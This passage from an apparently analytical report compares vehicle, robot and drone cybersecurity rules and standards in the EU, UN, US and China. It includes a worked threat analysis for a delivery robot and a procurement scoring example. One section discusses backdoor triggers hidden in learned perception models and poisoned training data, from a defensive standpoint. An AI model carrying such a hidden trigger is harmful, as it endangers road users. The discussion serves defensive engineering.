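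A larger gap concerns remote staff. In May 2026 the drafting group listed remote assistance and connectivity among the subjects the first version does not address, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Regulation No. 155 partly fills the gap, because its annex includes attacks through back-end servers and systems that allow remote operation. In October the United Kingdom proposed definitions for remote driving, remote assistance and other kinds of support, and suggested possible new requirements for how a car should behave when expected support doesn't arrive.

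The United Kingdom has also found requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no provision for assessing them, and assessments that match no requirement (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Japan has warned that some newer systems use a single AI model for everything from perception to decisions, which makes it hard to find the root cause of an accident (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). If investigators can't work out why a car braked, they may not be able to tell an attack from a mistake.

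The data recorder should help, but *Shaping the standard* (2026), from the European suppliers' lobby CLEPA, warns that excessive data retention would raise storage costs and complicate vehicle design. Although CLEPA has an interest in cheaper rules, storing more data also gives an intruder more to steal.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

Robotic mowers, delivery robots and most small drones fall instead under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers "products with digital elements", a category that includes both baby monitors and warehouse robots. Most of the act applies from 11 December 2027.

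Under the Act, the product itself must reach the market without known exploitable flaws, with secure default settings and with protection against unauthorised access. Server software counts as part of the product if the maker is responsible for it and the product couldn't perform one of its functions without it. The servers that let strangers command Pudu's delivery robots would almost certainly qualify. Makers therefore gain much less from moving functions into the cloud to escape the rules, which Leverett and colleagues expected them to do.

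The maker must also assess risks, test regularly, give researchers an address for reporting flaws, fix them and disclose the ones it has fixed. It must draw up a software bill of materials covering at least the top-level components, though Medam points out that it need not show the list to customers. The support period must normally be at least five years, but can be shorter if people will use the product for less time.

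Reporting duties came first, and have applied since 11 September 2026. They start when a maker learns that someone is actively exploiting a flaw in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the maker must then send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, or within a month for a severe incident. The maker reports once, through a single European platform, to a national incident response team, which normally shares the report with its counterparts in other affected countries.

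A flaw counts as "actively exploited" only when the maker has reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it. Andreas Makris proved that an attack was possible when he had his own Yarbo mower run him over, but he was not a malicious actor, so that evidence alone would not start the 24-hour deadline. This seems reasonable, since requiring makers to report every laboratory demonstration within a day would flood the system. However, the reports will show where makers notice attacks but not how many dangerous flaws exist.

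The reporting duty covers products sold years ago, but the duty to draw up a software bill of materials applies to older units only if someone substantially modifies them after December 2027. A unit counts as older based on when it reached the market, not when the maker launched the model, so two identical mowers sold a month apart could fall under different duties for as long as they are in use.

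A maker that breaks the main requirements faces a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In the hypothetical fleet of 10,000 robots, a mandate worked only if the expected cost of breaking it exceeded $320,000 a year. If we treat euros and dollars as equal, a €15 million fine is enough when the yearly chance of incurring it is just over 2%. If authorities typically fined offenders €1 million, the chance would have to be 32%. The Act sets only the maximum fine, so much of the deterrent effect depends on how many inspectors each country hires.

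Most makers will be able to assess their own products, but the Act requires stricter checks for certain categories, such as firewalls. Some researchers argue that AI tools for finding flaws undermine the Act.

### What falls outside the Act

The Act excludes vehicles under the EU's type-approval law, medical devices and certified aviation products. It therefore does not cover a surgical robot, but it probably covers a robot that only carries medicines around a hospital, because being used in a hospital does not make a machine a medical device. It also excludes large drones certified like aircraft, but covers ordinary camera drones.

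The boundary is hardest to draw for cars. Medam classified 75 vehicles, chargers, apps and accessories, drawn mainly from hacking-contest target lists and public records of flaws. Sixteen did not fit neatly under one set of rules. Under Medam's main interpretation, three of them were outside both the Cyber Resilience Act and any compulsory approval under Regulation No. 155.

For example, neither the Act nor Regulation No. 155 binds the maker of a tracker designed and sold only for motorcycles. EU law exempts motorcycle equipment from the Act on the grounds that the Regulation gives equivalent protection, but the Regulation binds only the maker of the motorcycle. If the same tracker is also sold for cars, the Act applies to it.

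Medam's count of products outside both regimes could rise from three to 25, depending on how vehicle accessories are classified. A separate UN rule on electromagnetic interference lets makers seek approval for accessories as vehicle "components". If eligibility for that approval is enough to make a dashcam a component, the Act does not apply to it. In July 2026 the Commission published guidance under which the Act covers parts that are not exclusively suitable for vehicles and are sold through open channels such as shops. That guidance does not bind courts, and Medam's classification is one researcher's reading of the texts. Still, a dashcam maker could reasonably be unsure which law it has to follow.

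Even when a product clearly falls under one law, a flaw in it can endanger products that fall under another. Suppose the maker of a home charger finds a flaw that lets attackers reach the cars plugged into it. It must fix the charger and, if the flaw is in someone else's component, tell whoever maintains that component. Medam found no provision requiring it to tell the car maker. The car maker must watch for threats, but its duty to manage dependencies extends only to its own sub-organisations and to suppliers and service providers under contract. A short amendment requiring product makers to warn affected vehicle makers would solve most of this problem.

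On Medam's reading of the guidance, the Act may cover the part of a server that handles remote unlocking for a car company's phone app, but it does not cover the part of the same server that serves only the vehicle.

### Other European laws

The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, most directly addresses the injuries that a hijacked robot might cause. Under its section on protection against corruption, connecting another device, including a remote one, must not lead to a hazardous situation. Makers must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and intentional corruption, and the machine must keep evidence of interventions in that software. Control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. A mower that strangers can re-arm over the internet after someone has pressed its emergency stop would have great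 difficulty meeting these requirements.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level. Unlike the annex to Regulation No. 155, it names attacks on AI itself, such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause model errors. Under the 2026 amendments, the duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars or certified aircraft, but the Commission must take its requirements into account when writing future rules for them. For now, the law therefore protects a robotaxi's model less explicitly than the model in a recruitment tool.

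The new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, once each country has put it into national law. Anyone injured by a defective product, including a pedestrian who didn't buy it, can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. Software counts as a product. Courts must consider safety-relevant security requirements when deciding whether a product is defective, and a maker can be liable for failing to supply a security update needed for safety. A hacker's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce the maker's liability.

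The Directive also makes it easier for victims to prove their claims. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. In Shavell's model, these powers make victims more likely to sue, and probably more likely to win, but they don't solve the problem of firms with too few assets to pay.

### The United States and China

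American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, none of which deals specifically with cybersecurity. Sidley explains that federal law requires these standards to be specific and objective. A duty to assess risks exhaustively, or to argue that a car is free from unreasonable risk, does not easily meet that requirement. This may be partly why Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't write the UN's automated-driving rules into its own regulations.

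NHTSA can still act against a vehicle that turns out to have a dangerous defect. It is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, with potential chapters on safety management, safety cases and remote assistance. No chapter is named for cybersecurity, although several could address it. The public can comment until July 2027.

The binding American rule on vehicle security, issued by the Commerce Department in January 2025, restricts technology and manufacturers by origin. Companies may not knowingly import or sell passenger vehicles with connectivity or automated-driving software from suppliers linked to China or Russia. The software ban begins with model year 2027, and a ban on connectivity hardware follows with model year 2030. Makers controlled from either country may not sell connected cars in the United States, even if they build them there. Companies declare their own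 compliance. The hardware ban does not cover automated-driving sensors, so cars may still use Chinese LiDAR units. Other American origin rules deal with drones.

China's mandatory vehicle cybersecurity standard, GB 44495-2024, requires a management system much like the one in Regulation No. 155. It also sets technical requirements and test methods for external connections, communications, updates and data. It has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026 and will extend to existing types in January 2028.

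A separate Chinese standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, applies to new types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reported that the industry ministry planned to build on the UN text with more detailed technical requirements. China therefore helped write a flexible international rule and then adopted a stricter one at home.

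### Process, product or origin

Most of these laws mix several types of rule:

| Rule | Type | Who checks | Main dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 155 | Mostly process, with product mitigations in the annex | Approval authority | In the EU, new cars, buses and lorries since July 2024 |
| UN Regulation No. 156 | Mostly process | Approval authority | Already compulsory in the EU |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Mostly process, plus a safety case for the product | Approval authority | About 30 January 2027 at the earliest |
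| Cyber Resilience Act | Product and process | Usually the maker | Reporting since September 2026, the rest from December 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation | Product | Usually the maker | January 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Product | Maker or outside body | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Product Liability Directive | Product, judged after harm | Courts | Products sold after 9 December 2026 |
| US connected-vehicle rule | Origin | The company, by declaration | Model years 2027 and 2030 |
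| China's GB 44495-2024 | Process and product | Government authority | January 2026 and January 2028 |

Supporters of origin rules worry that a supplier could deliver clean software, pass every inspection and later send out a malicious update under pressure from its government. Ordinary testing can't catch this. Critics usually object that origin rules ignore the quality of the code, which is true but doesn't address this risk. An origin rule makes sense as a defence against a few governments, as long as nobody relies on it to stop other attackers.

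Product rules are easier to check but can limit makers to one defence. The Cyber Resilience Act mostly avoids this by stating aims, such as protection against unauthorised access, and leaving the technique open, though an aim is harder to test than a technique. "No known exploitable flaws" is also an awkward test, because a maker that doesn't look for flaws will know of very few, so the Act adds a process rule requiring regular testing. The Machinery Regulation shows product rules at their best, because an inspector can check compliance by pressing the emergency stop and trying to re-arm the machine from another room.

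Process rules suit a threat that keeps changing, and they use the maker's knowledge of its own design. Regulation No. 155 partly addresses the complaint that such rules reward paperwork by requiring the authority to test a real vehicle and to refuse approval if the maker left an identified risk untreated.

Regulation No. 155 requires only "proportionate" mitigations and sets no threshold for how much risk a maker may accept. Suppose the invented fleet consisted of robotaxis, and most of the loss from a takeover fell on people other than the maker. The Regulation defines risk to include harm to individuals as well as to the organisation, so an honest assessment would count the injured pedestrians. But if the authority lets the maker weigh the loss as its shareholders would, the maker can skip the $400,000 protection and still complete the required paperwork. A process rule corrects the incentive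 only when an examiner is prepared to dispute the maker's judgement, and to do that the examiner needs an agreed account of what a competent assessment involves. The Regulation offers very little guidance on this, apart from a footnote that gives ISO/SAE 21434 and two other standards as examples.

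## How technical standards direct design work, and what engineers say about them

ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, is the closest the car industry has to an agreed description of competent security work. It covers a road vehicle's electronics from first design to scrapping. Engineers who follow it must analyse threats step by step, but they choose the defences themselves.

### Who writes standards, and how they become binding

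Companies usually write the standards they will use. An interviewee in Automotive IQ's *A Comprehensive Guide to UNECE R155/R156 Compliance* describes standards as reference documents that members of an industry usually design under an authority such as SAE. SAE is an engineers' association that published ISO/SAE 21434 jointly with ISO. Governments sometimes commission standards instead. Britain commissioned PAS 11281, a 2018 guide to how security affects safety in connected vehicles, with the consultancy Adelard as technical author.

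Vehicle makers have a strong reason to use ISO/SAE 21434, although no law requires it. A maker that doesn't use it must convince an approval authority under Regulation No. 155 that its own method is as good. Once a maker adopts the standard, it can write it into its suppliers' contracts.

Courts can also give a voluntary document legal force. A 2018 Ohio law gives a business a defence against data breach lawsuits if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as the one from NIST, the US federal standards institute. Choi reports in *NIST's Software Un-Standards* that this law has become central to the argument that NIST's documents could set a legal baseline for software.

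Choi, a law professor, thinks this faith in NIST is misplaced because its recent cybersecurity and AI frameworks avoid concrete metrics and allow a wide range of practices. If states extended Ohio's approach to injuries caused by robots, makers could escape liability without having to meet any minimum that a court could measure. Under Shavell's model, this would be a bad result, because lawmakers would weaken liability without gaining real regulation.

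### Three complaints about standards

Critics object that standards bodies charge for documents that have legal effects. The price matters little to a car maker, but it may matter to an independent repairer or an injured pedestrian's lawyer, especially if a standard has many parts sold separately. Standards bodies reply that sales pay for the drafting. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the European Commission had to disclose some harmonised standards on toy safety, because they form part of EU law and the public has an overriding interest in reading them. ISO/SAE 21434 is not a harmonised standard, so the ruling doesn't obviously give the public free access to it.

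Standards also take a long time to write. NIST estimated that its early computing standards took an average of three years in-house and five with an industry group. Choi notes that it published only 27 in its first decade of this work, most of them on simple matters such as magnetic tape. Fast-track documents like PAS 11281 are one way to reduce the delay. Delay also matters less for a standard that sets out a method than for one that lists defences, since engineers can apply a threat analysis method designed in 2021 to an attack discovered in 2026.

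The complaint about large firms is harder to answer, because committee work takes engineers' time and large firms can spare more of it. In *Security Assurance Cases for Road Vehicles*, Mohamad, Åström and colleagues (2020) describe the relevant rules and standards as "at times, somewhat fuzzy" and rely on experts from two Swedish vehicle makers to interpret them. Those experts could do so because they also sat on standards committees, whereas a start-up with no one on a committee has to work from the text alone.

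People who build vehicles know what is feasible, so they need to be involved in writing vehicle standards. This is the usual defence of their influence, but it doesn't explain why small firms, repairers and pedestrians should have so little say. Large firms don't always get what they need from the process either. NXP, a major chip supplier, complains that neither a regulation nor a standard gives it a common list of threats to agree on with its customers.

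### A threat analysis, step by step

Suppose a company builds a robot that carries medicines from a hospital pharmacy to a clinic across the street, and remote staff drive it when it gets stuck. ISO/SAE 21434 was written for road vehicles and may not cover a robot this small, but its method for threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) transfers easily. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) describes each step of a TARA using the standard's own example of a car headlamp.

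The engineers first set the boundary of the system under analysis, which here includes the robot's driving function and its link to the remote staff. They then list the assets inside it, meaning anything of value, and decide which property of each needs protection: confidentiality, integrity or availability. One asset is the stream of movement commands, whose integrity matters most because a false command could move the robot.

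They then write a damage scenario, which describes harm to a road user. In this case, the robot rolls into traffic and a cyclist crashes into it. The engineers rate the impact on safety, money, operation and privacy separately, each as severe, major, moderate or negligible. The safety impact in this scenario is severe.

The scale measures consequences for road users, so it includes the cyclist's injuries even if the maker will never pay for them. But its highest rating is "severe", so a company that wants to distinguish one runaway robot from a hijacked fleet of 10,000 has to add that distinction itself.

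A threat scenario describes the cause of the damage, which here is that an outsider impersonates the remote staff and the robot follows the outsider's command. The attack path lists the steps: the outsider obtains a staff member's login, enters the assistance system and sends the robot a command.

Next, the engineers rate how feasible that path is, as high, medium, low or very low. One method bases the rating on the time, expertise, knowledge of the target, opportunity and equipment that an attacker needs. Another bases it only on how remote the attacker can be, with higher ratings for attacks that work from further away. The engineers use the first method and choose medium, because the attack needs some skill and patience but no special equipment.

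The standard's headlamp example combines the two ratings in this matrix, where 5 is the highest risk:

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The robot's risk value is 4. The company can avoid the risk, reduce it, share it or accept it. To avoid it, the company would have to give up remote driving. Insurance would share the cost but would not make the cyclist's injuries less severe. The team decides to reduce the risk and sets a security goal that the robot must move only on commands from authorised staff.

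A goal like that is still too vague to test. The engineers turn it into a requirement that the robot reject any movement command without a fresh digital signature, made with a key that a staff member on duty holds on a physical token. The token is essential because a stolen password would still work if the company's server signed commands for anyone who had logged in. Testers can check the requirement by logging in without a token and sending a command, by altering a genuine command, and by replaying an old one. The robot should stay still each time.

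This covers one threat to one asset. An engineer then has to repeat the work at a lower level. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) lists additional things to consider at that level, including the exact chip, the software version and the debug ports.

### How a changed rating changes the design

Suppose a company's policy is to reduce every risk to 3 or less. This threshold is made up, but a real company would also have to choose one.

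If the team had rated the attack's feasibility as low, the risk would have been 3 and the robot would have kept its password login. With a medium rating, adding the token makes the attack harder, which lowers its feasibility to low and the risk to 3. But a team using the method based on remoteness would probably rate the same attack's feasibility as high, because the link runs over the internet, and the token would then not be enough.

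One option is to add a separate controller that stops the robot at the kerb whenever traffic is near, whatever the remote staff command. An intruder could still strand the robot or block the pavement, so the team rates the remaining impact as moderate. Starting from high feasibility, the choices look like this:

| Design | Feasibility | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password login only | High | Severe | 5 |
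| Physical token | Medium | Severe | 4 |
| Separate controller | High | Moderate | 3 |
| Both | Medium | Moderate | 2 |

Of the two measures, only the controller meets the policy on its own. In a machine that can hurt people, limiting what commands can do may matter more than better securing the channel that carries them. The limit works only if nobody can override the controller through the same channel, as Andreas Makris did with the emergency stop on his Yarbo mower. The company may still want the token for other reasons, such as preventing an intruder from stealing the medicines.

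A disagreement over one word can determine whether a robot gets an extra controller, and such disagreements are common. NXP reports that it struggles to agree with customers on how feasible an attack is, and notes that an annex to the standard offers three ways to rate this.

The result can change with the method used to rate feasibility. Marques and colleagues replaced the standard's feasibility rating with data from a public catalogue of attack patterns. A forged signal that turns off a headlamp at night scores 4 in the standard's example but 3 under their method. They suggest that theirs may be more realistic, but they don't compare either score with real attacks.

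Their method also appears to contain a mistake. It gives an attack one point if it needs little skill and five if it needs a lot, but treats attacks with higher totals as more feasible. If the skill points were reversed, the forged signal would still score 3, but the second attack they tested would rise from 2 to 3 and no longer match the standard's result. An approval authority that sees only the final number could not notice such a mistake.

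### Security levels and safety arguments

The IEC 62443 series, written for factories and other industrial sites, bases its security requirements on the kind of attacker expected. Engineers divide a site into zones, joined by controlled connections called conduits, and give each zone a target security level from 1 to 4. Level 1 protects against accidental misuse, level 2 against deliberate attackers with simple means, level 3 against attackers who know industrial systems, and level 4 against attackers who also have extensive resources.

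Each level has its own list of requirements. At level 3, for example, people who connect over an untrusted network need more than a password. If the hospital's engineers put the robot's control system in a level 3 zone, they would end up with something like the token without rating any attack paths.

Security levels make IEC 62443 easier to write into a contract and easier to check. Choosing the level is difficult because someone has to guess who will attack. The standard's zones also suit a factory better than a robot that spends half its day on a public pavement.

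*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) describes UL 4600 as a standard that guides developers through a safety case for fully automated vehicles. The safety case has to consider security, but UL 4600 leaves most of the detailed security work to other standards.

PAS 11281 deals more directly with the connection between security and safety. According to Adelard, it aims to ensure that security risks do not create unacceptable safety risks. It sets outcomes and suggests some features that adequate security would normally have. A safety case for the delivery robot would therefore have to cover an impostor on the remote link as well as a lost connection. Adelard also says that PAS 11281 helps companies interpret the UN rules on vehicle security. This is plausible, but Adelard sells advice on using the PAS.

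None of these standards replaces the others. ISO/SAE 21434 produces a ranked list of risks, IEC 62443 produces a set of required defences, and UL 4600 and PAS 11281 produce an argument about whether people will be safe. A robot maker that used only ISO/SAE 21434 could protect a link well but have no account of what happens when that protection fails.

### What the methods handle poorly in learned components

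Suppose the delivery robot recognises kerbs with a trained model, and someone has hidden a trigger in it. The early steps of the threat analysis still work. The model is an asset, its integrity needs protection, and the possible damage is severe.

It is hard to judge how feasible an attack is, because that depends on who could have tampered with the training data, and the maker may have bought the data from a company that bought it from someone else. Testing, the last step, is harder still. "The model contains no hidden trigger" is a clear requirement, but testers don't know what the trigger looks like, and a model that passes a million tests may still fail on the next image.

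Chance and colleagues identify a more general problem with most standards, which depend on engineers being able to state a system's requirements completely and precisely before it goes into use, then design, build and test against them. This works for a signature check but not for recognising pedestrians, because nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like.

They also argue that systems which keep learning after release need continuous checks during operation. The checks are less urgent for vehicles whose makers freeze the model between approved updates, but they would still help, because a hidden trigger does nothing until someone uses it.

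Some guidance addresses learned components, including AMLAS, a six-stage method for building a safety argument around machine learning. AMLAS expresses safety requirements in terms of a model's performance and robustness, and covers models that learn from labelled examples before release. However, a model that performs well in fog and rain can still fail when an attacker shows it a particular sticker, so robustness to ordinary variation is weak evidence of security.

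Newer documents deal with attackers explicitly. In 2025 ETSI, a European standards body, published baseline security requirements for AI systems. Developers must track and protect models and training data as assets, document where the data came from, and monitor the system's behaviour after release. For the delivery robot, these requirements would add useful entries to the threat analysis and make tampering harder to hide, but they would not give testers a way to prove that a model has not been tampered with.

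Until such a test exists, the separate controller at the kerb is probably the better investment, because it limits the damage from a bad decision whether the cause is a forged command, a poisoned model or an ordinary mistake.

### Security arguments at two vehicle makers

ISO/SAE 21434 also requires a cybersecurity case, the security counterpart of a safety case. Researchers usually call it a security assurance case. Mohamad (2021) explains the structure in *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems*. Engineers divide a broad claim, such as "the robot obeys only authorised staff", into narrower claims until a piece of evidence, such as a test result, can support each one. They also state their assumptions. One of Mohamad's examples is the assumption that they have identified all relevant threats. If that is false, the rest of the argument may not matter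 much.

Mohamad, Åström and colleagues studied what a large Swedish car maker and a large Swedish truck maker wanted from these cases. Their 28 participants included two university researchers. Panels of security leaders at both companies first discussed what a case should look like. The truck maker then held a workshop where 12 people, in three groups, spent 45 minutes thinking of ways to use one. Ten security experts ranked the ideas, and the study team interviewed a key person for each of the top five. One of those interviewed was a senior lawyer.

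Mohamad's thesis reports 13 uses for security assurance cases, across a vehicle's life and many different jobs. Experts at the companies also identified 13 laws, standards and guidelines that either required such a case or would be easier to meet with one. Mohamad's review of the academic literature found that none of the published methods accounted for the car industry's constraints, and few included a way to check a case's quality.

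The study is good evidence of what these two companies hoped for shortly before ISO/SAE 21434 came out, but weaker evidence that security cases are useful. Three of the five authors worked for Volvo Cars or the truck maker AB Volvo. A security expert from the interviewee's company, also an author, sat in on every interview, and an employee might hesitate to criticize the idea in front of a colleague who was promoting it.

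Mohamad and colleagues then designed their own method, CASCADE, which builds the argument around assets and includes quality checks. Security experts at a large vehicle maker judged that it would fit their development process. The researchers did not test whether it led to a more secure vehicle.

For *Managing Security Evidence in Safety-Critical Organizations* (2024), Mohamad, Steghöfer and colleagues held seven two-hour interviews at six European companies, four in the automotive industry and two in medicine. They concluded that the companies were not managing their security evidence well enough to meet the growing demands of certifiers and standards bodies. The companies often failed to recognise that documents they already had, such as design reviews, could serve as evidence. The researchers blamed gaps in education and a lack of processes.

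During recruitment for that study, many companies in Europe and the United States said that the subject was on their agenda but that nobody was working on it yet. The six that took part were therefore probably ahead of the rest.

### How experts look for threats

Experienced people don't necessarily think in the orderly sequence that the standards describe. Thompson, McLaughlin and colleagues (2024), in *There are rabbit holes I want to go down*, watched 12 medical-device security experts identify threats and defences while thinking aloud. Each expert had up to 30 minutes per device and saw two of three realistic but invented devices: an insulin pump, a surgical robot and a DNA sequencer.

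In 11 of the 24 sessions, the experts moved around the system ad hoc. In six they went through the components in order, in one they went through pairs of connected components, and in the other six they traced a use of the device, such as a surgeon moving the robot's arm. Half the experts changed approach between devices. Some started with a defence and named the threat it was meant to stop only later, if at all.

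The ad hoc approach may be sensible. Following one use from end to end can reveal problems that examining each part separately would miss, and experts said that strict methods kept them from pursuing promising ideas. Thompson and colleagues did not measure whether the ad hoc approach found more or fewer threats.

More worryingly, no participant checked the finished analysis for gaps. Only two considered an attack that harmed many patients at once, although the American regulator asks manufacturers to analyse that possibility. Leaving out this kind of attack would be a serious omission for a fleet of robots with a shared control server. A security assurance case could easily rest on the assumption that the engineers had found every threat, even though nobody had checked.

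The experts also struggled to combine safety and security. Eleven of the 12 discussed safety when considering threats, and half wanted to join the two kinds of risk management, but they knew of no suitable method. The most experienced participant said, "[I] cannot hold both concepts in my mind at the same time". PAS 11281 is meant to address this problem for vehicles, but the remark suggests that a standard may not be enough unless people from both fields take part.

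Studies of other groups found similar habits. Kaur, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Threat modeling is very formal, it's very technical*, interviewed 25 developers of open-source software, which many robots use. Nearly all worked informally, and most lacked the time, expertise or tools for anything more systematic. In *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (2026), device makers and consultants told researchers that security analyses often overlook hardware, including debug interfaces. They were commenting on a new method designed to include hardware, so the question may have encouraged that answer.

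Approval authorities can learn little from a tidy threat analysis about how engineers produced it. Engineers can fill in the steps of ISO/SAE 21434 in order after an hour of disorganised discussion or of copying from the previous model's analysis. An examiner would learn more by picking a component for which the analysis lists no threats and asking the engineers why.

### Engineers working under Regulation No. 155

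The delivery robot's remote link would involve several departments. One team programs the robot, another runs the servers, and the factory installs the secret keys. For *Cross-Divisional Cybersecurity Risk Management in Automotive*, Wagner (2025) interviewed security professionals at six vehicle makers to find out how such departments work together.

Fraunhofer AISEC's *Mastering Cross-Divisional Cybersecurity Risk Management in the Automotive Industry*, an account of the same research from Wagner's institute, reports that Regulation No. 155 was central to most of the companies' security work. Only four of the six companies had a strategy for managing risks across departments, and those four often applied theirs inconsistently. Some departments rated risks in spreadsheets and others in specialised software, and their scales were rarely compatible.

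Standards contributed to the confusion because they use different vocabularies. Vehicle engineers tend to follow ISO/SAE 21434, IT departments the ISO/IEC 27000 family, and factories IEC 62443. ISO/SAE 21434 requires companies to set up communication between these groups and to document the groups' assumptions about one another's systems. But it gives little detail on how to do this, and interviewees said departments rarely shared these assumptions.

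In the robot's case, the vehicle team might rate an attack as low risk because it assumes the server team has protected the staff logins. The server team might leave those logins weakly protected because it assumes the robot will reject dangerous commands. Both analyses could look reasonable to an examiner who read them separately.

All six interviewees rated the potential benefit of managing these risks together as high or very high. These ratings should carry less weight than their descriptions of what goes wrong, because it is easy to agree that cooperation would be good and because Fraunhofer AISEC, which develops shared methods and tools with vehicle makers, has an interest in the answer.

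For *Contextualizing Security and Privacy of Software-Defined Vehicles*, De Vincenzi, Pesé and colleagues (2024) surveyed more of the supply chain, but only 11 of the 22 industry experts they invited gave complete responses, and only two of those 11 worked at vehicle makers. The respondents strongly agreed that insecure interfaces between programs were a critical danger. De Vincenzi and colleagues rightly treat the results as indicative, since one more answer could move a percentage by several points.

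These studies show how some companies do the work that regulation requires, but not whether they do it because of regulation. None of them compares the same companies before and after Regulation No. 155, or compares companies it covers with similar companies it doesn't.

### What engineers report and what products show

People who agree to a long interview about security probably care about it more than their colleagues do and work for companies with less to hide. Thompson and colleagues recruited five of their 12 participants through the lead author's business contacts. They say the results probably reflect the participants' best effort, because the exercise did not require them to work within a budget or meet a launch date.

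This bias makes reports of problems more believable than reports of success. If companies confident enough to take part can't find their own security evidence, the ones that declined are unlikely to be doing better. But when such companies report that a method works well, the average company may find it much less useful. Reports of problems are less believable when the researchers have a solution to offer, because their questions may lead people to exaggerate the problem.

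Self-reports also tend to overstate how well security practices work. Many of the open-source developers in the study by Kaur and colleagues overestimated what theirs achieved. Thompson and colleagues avoided some of this bias by watching experts work, but they saw only what experts do in an hour with an invented device.

Very little research follows the work through to the product. Thompson and colleagues cite a classroom experiment in which 14 student teams designed a secure hub for connected devices. Teams that analysed threats more thoroughly wrote code with fewer flaws, though the better programmers may simply have been better at both tasks. In another study they cite, people applied the same method to the same systems and got widely varying results.

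Researchers could compare real threat analyses with flaws later found in the same products, but companies rarely let them. Czekster (2025), in *Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues*, notes that organisations keep their threat models private, mainly because they fear helping attackers or competitors. That is a fair reason not to publish them, but a weaker reason to withhold them from approval authorities, which already examine makers' risk assessments. An authority could check, for example, whether attacks that a maker rated as "very low" later turned out to be easy.

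## What public buyers demand and what purchasing records show

An approval authority can only check whether a product meets the rules, but a public buyer can reject one that meets them all. The buyer can also demand things the law doesn't require, such as access to the maker's threat analysis. Purchasing records show what the buyer asked for, what it paid and how many companies bid, but they rarely show whether the product was harder to attack.

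### Where a buyer can act

Suppose a British county council wants drones to inspect its bridges. It can consult makers before it writes a tender. It might learn that four of them could promise security updates for five years but only one could promise them for ten. Requiring ten years would then leave the council with a single bidder. But makers have an interest in steering the council towards what they already sell.

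The specification sets out what every bid must offer. If it requires drones to reject unsigned software updates, the buyer rules out any drone that accepts them, however cheap. The buyer then ranks the remaining bids using the award criteria. Under the Procurement Act 2023, British public bodies choose the "most advantageous" tender, which need not be the cheapest.

Contract clauses govern what the maker does after signing. For example, a clause can require it to tell the council about any serious flaw within a day. The council can also hold back part of the price until acceptance tests are done, in which its own testers try to fly one of the council's drones from another customer's account.

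Update and exit terms matter most late in a drone's life. The contract can set the support period and require the maker to deposit its source code with a third party, who releases it to the council if the maker goes out of business. This would fill a gap in UN Regulation No. 155. Someone would still need a signing key to issue updates that the drones accept, and a deposited key would be a target for theft.

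The council has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract. Afterwards, changing supplier means retraining pilots and replacing batteries, chargers and software, so any terms it forgot to ask for will be expensive to add.

### A worked tender

Two makers bid for the council's contract. Bid A costs £1.0 million and scores 50 out of 100 for security. Bid B costs £1.1 million and scores 90. The council scores price by dividing the lowest bid by each bid, so A gets 100 and B gets 90.9. If *w* is the weight on security, the totals are:

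A: 100(1 − *w*) + 50*w*

B: 90.9(1 − *w*) + 90*w*

| Security weight | Bid A | Bid B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95.0 | 90.8 | A |
| 18.5% | 90.7 | 90.7 | Roughly a tie |
| 30% | 85.0 | 90.6 | B |

The weight given to security determines how much extra the council will pay for it. At 10%, B would win only if it cost less than about £1.047 million, so the council would pay at most about £47,000 more for B's extra 40 points. At 30%, it would pay up to about £207,000 more. An official who picks 10% because it seems reasonable may not realise that this rules out the safer drone.

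The security weight also matters less if assessors can't tell the bids apart, since they may give them all middling marks. If they gave A 70 and B 80 for security, B would need a weight of nearly 48% to win.

Comparing prices over the same period of updates can help as much as raising the weight given to security. Suppose A includes updates for two years and B for five, and A's maker charges £40,000 for each extra year. A then costs £1.12 million over five years, which is more than B, even before anyone scores security.

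Alternatively, the council could set a pass mark of 60, which would exclude A. But if B's maker guesses that it has no serious rival, it has little reason to keep its price at £1.1 million.

### CMMC

The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the most ambitious attempt to check suppliers' security through contracts. The Pentagon relies on about 200,000 companies, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Companies that handle sensitive but unclassified information have had to follow NIST's security standards since 2017, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. For eight years, the Pentagon mostly relied on companies' own claims that they complied. When its inspector general reviewed ten research contractors in 2022, all ten were violating the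 standards.

CMMC mainly changes who does the checking:

| Level | Information the company handles | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive unclassified information | 110 | The company or, for defence-related information, an outside assessor, every three years |
| 3 | The most critical unclassified information | 134 | The Pentagon's own assessors, every three years |
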